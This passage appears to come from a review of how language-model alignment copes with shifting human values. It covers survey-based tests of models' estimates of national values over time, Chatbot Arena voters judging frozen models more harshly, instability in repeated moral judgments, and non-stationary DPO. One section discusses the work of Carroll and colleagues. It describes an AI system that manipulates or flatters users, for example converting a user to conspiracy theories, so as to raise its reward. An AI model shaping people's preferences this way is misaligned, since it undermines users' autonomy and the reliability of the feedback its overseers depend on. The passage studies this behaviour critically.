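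In the four most stable countries (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus), the models overstated the change. The median surveyed movement was 0.097 units, while the models' medians ranged from 0.113 to 0.170. This is weak evidence because Daryani and colleagues chose these countries for having moved so little, which means that even random errors in a model's positions would tend to make its movement look too large.

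Distance and overall direction also leave out when the change happened. Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model could get the direction right by moving every country that way. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues treated the change from one wave to the next as a step with a direction. They compared each step in the model's estimates with the country's real step over the same years, then shuffled the model's steps among the periods and compared them again. The difference is the timing signal:

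$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(m_i,s_i)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(m_{\pi(i)},s_i)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the country's surveyed step in period $i$, $m_i$ is the model's step, and $n$ is the number of steps. The cosine is 1 when two steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second term averages over the possible orders $\pi$ of the model's steps. Shuffling keeps the model's general direction of movement but removes the match between its steps and particular years. If a model reproduced only the general direction, $T$ would be around zero.

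Across the 36 countries that had moved measurably, the average timing signal was 0.123 for Gemini, 0.085 for Claude, 0.049 for GPT-5.5 and 0.003 for Qwen. Only Gemini's and Claude's were distinguishable from zero, Claude's barely. Most of the countries had three surveys, which give two steps and only one other order to compare. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the signals were larger, and GPT-5.5's was also distinguishable from zero. When Daryani and colleagues removed the nine countries with incomplete sets of questions, only Gemini's signal remained. Qwen reproduced the largest share of the distance but had no detectable timing signal in any version of the test, so a model can score well on the amount of change without showing when it occurred.

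The results for Japan show that a model can get the shape of a country's change roughly right and still badly misplace the country. Japan's surveyed position changed direction by 129° at wave 6, in the early 2010s, mainly along the self-expression axis. (A turn of 180° would mean going straight back.) Claude's estimates turned by 173° at the same wave and covered 79% of the surveyed distance around the bend. GPT-5.5's turned by 138° and covered 61%. Gemini's also turned sharply but covered only 44%, less than the half that Daryani and colleagues required, and Qwen's hardly turned. Claude followed the reversal most fully but was also the furthest from Japan's latest position, with an error of 0.47, which is more than the average country's distance from the centre of the map.

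The models reproduced few other reversals as well. Six countries had clearly reversed course, which gave 24 combinations of country and model, and only four of these combinations met both the turning and the distance requirements. For Zimbabwe, Claude's estimates turned by 150°, close to the real turn of 146°, but covered only 19% of the distance.

### Which year an undated answer resembles

Most people who ask a model about a society do not specify a year. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's undated position for the 36 moving countries with every available wave. Averaged over the countries, every model was closest to the latest wave. But the latest wave was the closest for only 36% of individual countries with Claude, 42% with GPT-5.5, 56% with Gemini and 58% with Qwen. The closest wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude.

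It is easy to read too much into these lags. An answer can match an earlier wave but not a future one, so errors in a model's position can lengthen the lag but can't make it negative. The errors are also large compared with the changes. In 12 of the 40 countries, the position moved less than 0.15 units per decade, less than any model's average error. Picking a wave at random for each country would match the latest one about 30% of the time and give an average lag of about eight years. Claude's results are not far from that, so they are better evidence that its undated answers fit no particular wave well than that it describes the world of seven years ago.

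The undated estimates in the other benchmark were similar. Saha and colleagues found that the newest survey was the closest match in 46% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. When there were two surveys, Llama 3.3 70B's estimate was closer to the newer one 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When there were three or more, its estimate was closest to the newest one 36.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% by chance.

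Putting a year in the prompt did little to help. In Daryani and colleagues' study, naming the year of the latest survey changed the models' average error by less than 0.01 units, though a date so close to the present was unlikely to have much effect. Saha and colleagues also tried older dates, which reduced the error by about 0.03 to 0.05 on questions where opinion had shifted very strongly but made the estimates slightly worse where it had changed little.

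*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with WVS waves 5 to 7, using 75 questions common to all three, and found that both models fitted the latest wave best. This finding is compatible with the results above because the study used a different method. It asked for the models' own opinions, not for an estimate of what people in a named country thought in a named year. It also averaged over a small set of countries whose opinions the models already matched reasonably well. Daryani and colleagues also found a closer fit to the latest wave in their averages, but it disappeared for many individual countries.

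Liu and colleagues suggest that models fit recent opinion because people today rate their answers and because recent text is more plentiful online, but they did not test either explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the models always give fairly liberal answers. If most societies have been moving towards secular and self-expression values, such answers will fit later waves better even if the models have no information about dates. Consistent with this, three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries too far towards self-expression.

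### Forecasting the next wave

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn from earlier surveys to predict how answers change. They studied 28 groups of people in China and 23 in the United States, defined by sex, age, education and income. They fine-tuned models on changes between waves 5 and 6, then gave them each group's most common answer in wave 6 and asked for its most common answer in wave 7. A fuller version of the method also selected three public events related to the question and added a model's short analysis of how they might have affected opinion.

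The largest gains came from Llama 3.1 8B on the Chinese groups. Its score rose from 46.5% to 77.4% on questions it had seen in training, and from 45.8% to 79.8% on new ones. Single-choice answers had to match exactly, while answers on a ten-point scale earned partial credit for near misses. The choice of events also affected scores. For the Chinese groups, Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning scored 67.3% when it had only the earlier answer and 72.2% with the selected events, but 49.6% with three events chosen at random.

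The gains are hard to interpret because the basic model in the comparison never saw the wave 6 answer. The most common answer often stays the same even when opinion shifts, as it did in Bangladesh, so repeating the wave 6 answer might score well, but Pi and colleagues do not report this baseline. The task was also not a true forecast, because the wave 7 answers date from 2017 and 2018 and the models are several years newer. Their training data may have included the results or articles about them. A fairer test would use models trained before a survey took place, or use wave 8 once its results are available.

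Some of the groups were also very small. One American group had eight respondents in wave 6 and nine in wave 7, so one or two different answers could change its most common answer. Pi and colleagues conclude that opinion is more volatile in the United States than in China, and that it changed most among young American women with mid-level education and high incomes. That group had only seven respondents in wave 6. The Chinese group that changed most had 217, so its change is less likely to be due to sampling error.

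### From describing values to acting on them

Three of these studies asked a model to predict how a population or group would answer a survey, and Liu and colleagues gave the model the questionnaire directly. None of them tested what a model does when a person asks it for help. A model could correctly report that 39% of Bangladeshi respondents in 2018 thought army rule was a good way to govern, and still refuse to help somebody plan a coup. It could also have an outdated estimate of public opinion about homosexuality and still give a gay user good advice.

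Errors in a model's estimates might still affect its behavior, for example when it advises a company on what customers in another country will find offensive, but that has to be tested separately. Researchers could choose subjects on which opinion has shifted, give models ordinary requests that touch on them, and compare the replies with what people in each period considered acceptable. Survey prompts are also limited as a test of knowledge because, as Daryani and colleagues point out, a model may hold information about earlier values that naming a year does not bring out.

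It is also unclear whether a model's behaviour should follow the latest survey. Liu and colleagues assume without argument that reflecting contemporary opinion is desirable. The case for it is that people reasonably expect an assistant to understand the society they live in, and one with the manners of 1996 would serve them badly. But in Bangladesh the share of people who considered army rule good rose from 7% to 39% between the two surveys. Training a model to match each new survey would have made it more favourable to military government.

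A model matched to the majority view instead would have opposed army rule in both years, hiding the growing disagreement. Where opinion later reversed, as it clearly did in six countries, a model updated after each survey wave would have had to undo part of an earlier update. A developer can use surveys to detect that values have changed, but still has to decide which changes the model should follow.

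## Chatbot Arena voters who judged unchanged models more harshly each month

Opinion surveys record what people think about society, but not how good an AI system's answer must be for them to accept it. That standard can also change, so when users complain that a model has got worse, the complaints alone do not show whether the model or their standard has changed.

### Cases where the product changed

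*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of questions from public opinion polls in March but only 22.1% in June. The share of its programs that passed a set of tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version added formatting marks around the code that stopped it from running. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed.

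The most famous result also needed correcting. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. On 500 non-primes, the March version still nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The reply concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had become less capable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and found a smaller fall, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version probably did better here than in the reply's test because many of the new non-primes were easy, such as even numbers.

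More recent complaints were also justified. In March and April 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes, including a lower default setting for how long the model reasoned and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. At first the company had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback.

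During the 2023 dispute, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Testing that idea requires people to keep judging a model that doesn't change.

### Blind votes on fixed models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found unchanged models that voters judged more harshly each month on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for answer A, answer B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it.

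Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked voters for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading scale. The "both are bad" button brings back some of that difficulty because, unlike choosing A or B, it requires an absolute judgment about whether even the better answer is good enough.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only the votes between two frozen models, whose versions do not change. Some were dated releases, such as gpt-4-0613, and others had published weights, such as Llama 2 70B Chat. They excluded names such as gemini-pro, which a company can reassign to a newer model without notice. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

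Their model of a vote is simple. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Suppose the answers rate 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though they also think the first is better. The share of rejections can therefore rise if thresholds rise, even if people don't change which answer they prefer. It can also rise if voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers $q_a$ and $q_b$. These two changes look the same in the votes, so the study treats both as voters becoming pickier.

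To estimate the trend, they fitted

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$, on pair $p$ at time $t$, rejected both answers, and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own level $\alpha_p$, so weak pairs that appear more often in some months do not distort the result. The slope $\beta$ is the monthly change in the rejection rate for the same pair, $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds optional prompt details, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is the error term.

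### More rejections, but similar choices

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Because 92% of the votes are from 2024, the monthly figure mostly describes that year. Estimating each month separately gives a total rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month.

Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period, so the trend comes from many overlapping pairs that voters judged for a few months each. Among pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. A simpler check compared May–October 2023 with February–August 2024 for the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

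Across the whole site, including models that can change, the share of votes rejecting both answers hardly moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved greatly over that period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. From January to August 2024, this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points for the whole period, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

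The relative judgments were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then stayed 4 to 6 points below it from December onward. Those early months had few votes and few models, so the fall may not mean much, but the evidence for stable choices covers only about nine months. The share is also an average over many pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

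### Changes in who was voting

Ratings of an unchanged product can fall because different people start rating it. Early users of a new technology are often enthusiasts, and later ones may be harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this by tracking voters by network address. Across 24,508 addresses with votes spread over at least a month, rejections from the same address rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared only votes from the same address on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. That estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is much less precise, with a standard error of 0.68.

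New voters also became harsher over time. With each later month of arrival, the probability that a voter's first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points for the same pair. Earlier voting on Arena could not have made these voters harsher, though they may have used better models elsewhere.

However, several people in an office can share a network address, and a returning voter on a new network looks like a newcomer. Some of the rise at the same address could therefore come from different people using it. This would explain the whole result only if harsher voters replaced milder ones at the same addresses about as fast as rejections rose overall, which seems unlikely.

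It is less certain why voters became harsher. Their next vote after meeting a strong model was no harsher, so meeting one does not seem to raise expectations immediately. Slow adjustment to better AI could explain the results, but the study did not measure which other models people had used. The average strength of the models on Arena also rose almost linearly over time, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months.

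### Prompts, serving and the website

Rejections would also rise if voters asked harder questions, if companies ran the same models differently, or if the website changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the estimate under conditions that should weaken each of these explanations:

| Votes used or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
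| Adjusted for prompt language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

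The trend remains in every row, but given the range, these factors could explain part of it. Prompts are the hardest to rule out because the public record of votes contains no prompt text, so the researchers had to rely on labels that a language model had assigned to each prompt, such as "complexity" and "domain knowledge". Those labels and other recorded details explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. If the unrecorded features were as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation to account for the whole rise. A better test would show people the same prompts and saved answers again months later.

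A frozen model can also give different answers if the company changes its settings or runs it on faulty equipment. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made several Claude models give worse answers, though the models' names stayed the same. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. These bugs came after the Arena votes, but similar faults could have occurred earlier. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used changes in answer length as a sign that a model might have changed, and only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their strict test of stability. Their test would miss a fault that made answers worse without changing their length. But rejections rose for models from many developers, and unrelated faults are unlikely to have caused such a common trend.

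The voting page changed 56 times during the study, eleven times substantially. On average, rejections jumped no more at those eleven changes than at ordinary dates chosen for comparison. The largest jump, 8.7 points, came in the last week of the data, when traffic to the site also surged. Without that week, the rise is 1.56 points a month.

### Using frozen models to correct for the drift

If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same rate, some frozen models can serve as a reference for the others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises between January and June by 8 percentage points for one model, and by 7 for pairs of frozen models that do not include it. The 1-point difference may be specific to that model.

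Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this correction on eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of them, and the average increase across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. Someone watching any of the seventeen alone could have concluded that it was getting worse. Subtracting the monthly changes estimated from other models' pairs reduced the average increase to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

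The correction shows that the models shared the drift, but not that the voters caused it. Harder prompts or a new page design would also affect every model, and the correction would remove those effects too. Fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, since only the judgment of them could change.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a reference for language models that developers use as judges. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. If the gap between its scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed, because the answers and the human scores have not. In all 60 runs, the method detected that a different version of Google's Gemini had replaced the original judge. However, the human scores reflect the standards people had when they gave them, so the method would also report drift if a developer updated the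 judge to match stricter users.

For the same reason, a developer may not want to remove all of the drift from its data. It can use a fixed standard to check whether its model has deteriorated, but it also needs users' current standard to tell whether they are satisfied now. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend that rating platforms publish ratings under both standards.

### Old ratings and old choices as training data

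An absolute rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, depends on the voter's standard at the time. The same answer might have been acceptable to a voter in 2023 but not to a similar voter in 2024. A reward model trained on ratings from both years will learn a mixture of the two standards. Recording the date of each rating would at least let the developer separate them.

Pairwise choices avoid this problem if the standard shifts equally for both answers. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so if a stricter judge takes the same amount $c$ off each, it cancels:

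$$\sigma\big((r_A-c)-(r_B-c)\big)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Where choices remain stable in this way, discounting old pairs would waste useful data. But the cancellation fails if people start to value something that only one of the answers has. Users who once liked long answers may come to prefer short ones, and individuals sometimes reverse a choice when asked again. A preference pair can also contain absolute judgments if someone made it by comparing two scores. A response that got 4 out of 5 in 2023 is not necessarily better than one that got 3 from a stricter judge in 2024.

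The way a leaderboard counts "both are bad" votes can also affect a model's score. Suppose a model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and the leaderboard counts every other vote as half a win for each side. If 80% of votes pick a winner, the model scores 63%. If only 60% do, it scores 60%, although it still wins two thirds of those votes. In the Arena data this made almost no difference, since ratings based only on votes with a winner had a correlation of 0.999 with the other ratings.

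Pairwise rankings have other weaknesses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Arena had also quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, which can make Bradley–Terry ratings unreliable when the prompts and opponents change. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

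It is unclear how far the finding about rising standards extends, because it comes from one preprint, its votes end in August 2024, and its voters chose to spend time comparing chatbots. The study also did not test whether moral or safety norms had changed. The data do not show whether a voter pressed "both are bad" because the answers were wrong, dull or offensive. Excluding votes flagged as involving refusals, the rise was still 1.60 points a month, so growing impatience with models that decline requests does not explain most of it.

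## People who answered the same moral questions differently in repeated sessions

The Arena study could track voters only by network address, and each vote was on a new pair of answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked known participants the same moral questions several times over one or two weeks.

The participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient: dependent children, years of life a transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited people to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave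 valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. The results cover those 404, who may be more careful than the people who dropped out.

Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. In one of the lopsided comparisons, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B did better on the other seven facts. In a harder one, A had waited longer, could work more and had no convictions, while B had more children and would gain more years.

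For each repeated question, Keswani and colleagues measured how often a person's answers differed from the patient that person chose most often. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten had a rate of 20%. The average rate was between 6% and 20%, depending on the question, and was lowest for the lopsided ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found similar figures for other moral questions. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one death would save five lives, and asked them again about a week later. Between 8% and 20% switched sides, depending on the dilemma.

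Each kidney question came up twice in a session, so the data could also be used to measure how often people contradicted themselves within half an hour. That rate would be a good estimate of plain inconsistency, and a higher rate across days would point to real change. The published stability figures combine inconsistency and change.

### A changed rule or an inconsistent one

To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

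$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.7. Somebody who keeps the same priorities but sometimes slips should have unstable answers and a fairly stable model. Somebody who starts to care more about children and less about waiting time should have a changing model.

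Agreement fell as the time between two sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided people at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated questions | Models fitted to each session | People | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | Did the same, but used more facts at the start |
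| Changing | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Used many facts, and changed their weights a lot |

Dividing at the median puts about half of any sample on the unstable side, so the 153 people in the last group can't be taken as the number whose morals changed. The two measures are also hard to separate. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so a person who answers carelessly will seem to have changed their priorities even if they haven't. This may partly explain why the two kinds of stability were so closely correlated (0.65).

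Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals were not just random noise, because they were more common on questions that a person found difficult and among people who weighed more facts. But noise would also produce more reversals on difficult questions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even people whose values never change will reverse themselves more often when they value the two options almost equally.

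Even a clear trend toward relying on fewer facts can have two explanations. People may have grown tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out through practice what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better.

### Predicting people from their earlier answers

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the choices. For each person, they trained two small neural networks: a preference model based on the Bradley–Terry formula and a supervised classifier. They also fine-tuned a single GPT-2 model on half of everybody's answers together.

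The preference model, the supervised model and GPT-2 all did worst on the people with changing answers and changing models. Keswani and colleagues report that the preference model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable people, and the supervised model's results were similar. The gap for GPT-2 was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group, even the most stable one. It models the average participant, so it misses what is particular to each person.

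These error rates come from testing on a held-out part of the same data, so they measure how predictable people are, not whether a model has become outdated. If a person contradicts their usual answer 20% of the time at random, no model can predict their answers correctly more than 80% of the time.

In a separate test of ageing, the researchers trained the preference model on a single session, using each of the first four in turn, and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the least stable group, error grew significantly with time after training on session 1, 3 or 4, but the increase after training on session 2 was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Error grew less for the other groups.

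For models trained on session 1, a regression in the paper's appendix implies that error rose modestly over the next four sessions, by roughly 4 percentage points for the least stable people and 2 for the most stable. The two groups' error rates started at about 24% and 14%, so most of the difference between them was unrelated to the age of the training data.

The growth may also not have come from changing values. If people answered more carelessly in later sessions, a model trained on an early session would make more errors on those sessions even if people's values had stayed the same. Training on a late session and predicting earlier ones would help separate the two explanations. The study also covered only days and had laypeople make hypothetical choices, so it can't show how much a doctor's judgment changes over several years.

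### Four reasons for one reversed answer

Suppose that Maria, an invented participant, gets the harder question described above. On Monday she chooses patient A, who has waited longer and has no convictions. On Thursday she chooses patient B, who has more children and would gain more years. Any of these could have happened in between:

| Cause | What happened | What a developer should learn from it |
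|---|---|---|
| Slip | The patients swapped sides on the screen and she clicked the wrong one | Keep Monday's answer |
| New information | She read that some hospitals register patients much earlier than others, so waiting time means less than she thought | Use Thursday's answer, and recheck other choices that depended on waiting time |
| Reflection | She decided that a past conviction shouldn't affect medical care | Use Thursday's answer, and recheck other choices that depended on convictions |
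| Outside influence | A chatbot kept telling her that parents should come first | Find out whether it gave her good reasons or just wore her down |

All four cases produce the same training data, a preference pair from Monday in which A is preferred and one from Thursday in which B is preferred. Training on both with equal weight would teach the model to have no preference between A and B, which is wrong in every case. If each pair had a date, the developer would know which answer came later but not why it changed.

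Designers of training methods therefore have to assume a reason for the changed answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat reversed labels as a sign of uncertainty in the annotation and adjust the training loss to tolerate them. Son and colleagues propose giving recent pairs more weight, which makes sense if people have changed their minds. If the assumption is wrong, the first approach would give too little weight to an answer Maria changed after reflection, and the second would give too much to one she changed by mistake.

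Maria might also have had no preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content clearly different scores, and judged that in 25 the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 14, they thought people had formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. The researchers classified the cases themselves and had selected them for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common such ratings are overall.

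In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be stricter, but whether it would be better is an open question.

Repeating a few questions is an easy way to expose slips, and asking how strongly people prefer an answer also helps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

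Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons to distinguish reflection from influence, though their own data call for some caution. People who had finished all five sessions scored the importance of each fact. These scores matched actual choices least well among those with the most stable answers, who said that many facts mattered but used only a few.

### Which self to serve

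Knowing why Maria changed her mind would still leave the question of whose preferences count, hers on Monday or hers on Thursday. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this out formally. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta$ is how a person in state $\theta$ would score what an AI system does. The system's actions can change both the world and the person's state of mind. Several possible goals for the system then have the same form:

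$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

$s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $H$ is the number of steps. The result depends on which $\theta$ is used for scoring. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food.

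Serving her initial preferences means using $\theta_0$ throughout, so the assistant refuses. This respects a commitment she made for good reasons, and it seems to remove any incentive for the assistant to change her mind. But it can hold people to views they have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it will go on encouraging those ways of thinking. Retraining it from time to time may not help, because by then he may ask for the same encouragement.

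It also does not fully remove the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

Another option is to serve a privileged state, $\theta^*$, which somebody has selected as the right one. For Alice, this might be her view when she was well informed and had thought calmly about her health. This option is attractive because it can discount both a craving and a panic, but somebody has to choose the moment, and that choice is itself a moral judgment. In the kidney study, somebody would have to decide whether the first session or the last showed people's real values, which can't be determined from their answers.

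The third option is to judge everything that happened by the preferences the person has in their final state, $\theta_H$. One reason to do this is that people often judge better in hindsight. If Alice ends up content with fast food, the assistant has succeeded by this standard. The objection is that the assistant could have caused this by soothing her worries about her health until she stopped caring.

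### When a model causes the change it follows

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. He scores being shown one at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, the system loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step. If every step is scored by his final view, the gain is immediate, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

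This can happen without the system intending to manipulate anybody, because training reinforces whatever leads to higher scores. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles serving final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Repeated updating adds a slower version of the same problem. If Maria's chatbot persuades her that parents should come first, her next preference pairs will favour parents. A developer who trains the next version on those pairs will find that it agrees with her more than the last one did, and may conclude that the update worked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their choices or shapes what they want. Keeping the old preferences is also risky. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving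 Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that holds people to their past preferences will fit a changing world less and less well.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Planning only one step ahead rules out slow persuasion but still allows clickbait, which works in one step. Using the preferences a person would have had without the system means not helping them improve those preferences, and it can still push them into a state they wouldn't want to be in. Forbidding any influence on preferences often leaves the system no option but to do nothing.

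Their most cautious proposal is to accept a system only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. Maria gave different answers on Monday and Thursday about who should get the kidney, so a system following this rule might have to leave the decision to her. That seems reasonable for one hard choice, but an assistant that did nothing whenever a person's past and present views conflicted would not be very useful.

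These cases are all small invented examples, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often real assistants change people's preferences. The kidney study doesn't show this either, because it didn't test an assistant's effect on people's answers. It does show how much answers vary over a week or so anyway, which a developer would need to know before attributing a change to the assistant. Comparing people who use an assistant with similar people who don't would give a better estimate of its effect. The developer would still have to decide whether the effect was welcome, because people often use a tutor or a therapy chatbot hoping it will change how they think.

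## Non-stationary DPO: giving recent preferences more weight

A developer that wants to serve people's current preferences usually has preference pairs from several years, and ordinary DPO weights them all equally. Son and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which gives older pairs less weight. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this method treats the present as the privileged state. The trained model stays fixed, so it starts to fall behind people's preferences again after deployment.

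### Why ordinary DPO cannot separate change from noise

DPO ignores the date of a preference pair, so it treats a real change of preference as noise. Suppose a developer has 100 judgments comparing responses $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt, with 80 favouring $A$ and 20 favouring $B$. The 20 may come from careless judges throughout the collection period, or everyone may have favoured $A$ until recently and then switched to $B$. Without dates, the training data are the same in both cases, so DPO produces the same model.

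If a share $q$ of the judgments favours $B$, the DPO loss is lowest when $B$'s reward exceeds $A$'s by $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. With $q = 0.2$, the gap is −1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for $A$. This is sensible when the disagreement comes from careless judging, because the majority is probably right. But if people have switched from preferring $A$ to preferring $B$, the model learns their old preference.

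### From a changing reward to a weighted loss

NS-DPO starts from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward also depends on the time step $t$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)\big)$$

Statisticians had already used models of this kind for sports tournaments, where a team's strength changes over time. Let $T$ be the present, with preference pairs from steps 1 to $T-1$. The developer wants the present reward, $r(x,y,T)$, but every pair reflects the reward at some earlier step. Son and colleagues make no assumption about the path the reward took. They fit the present reward to all the pairs and discount the older ones:

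$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,A_i,T) - r(x_i,B_i,T)\big)$$

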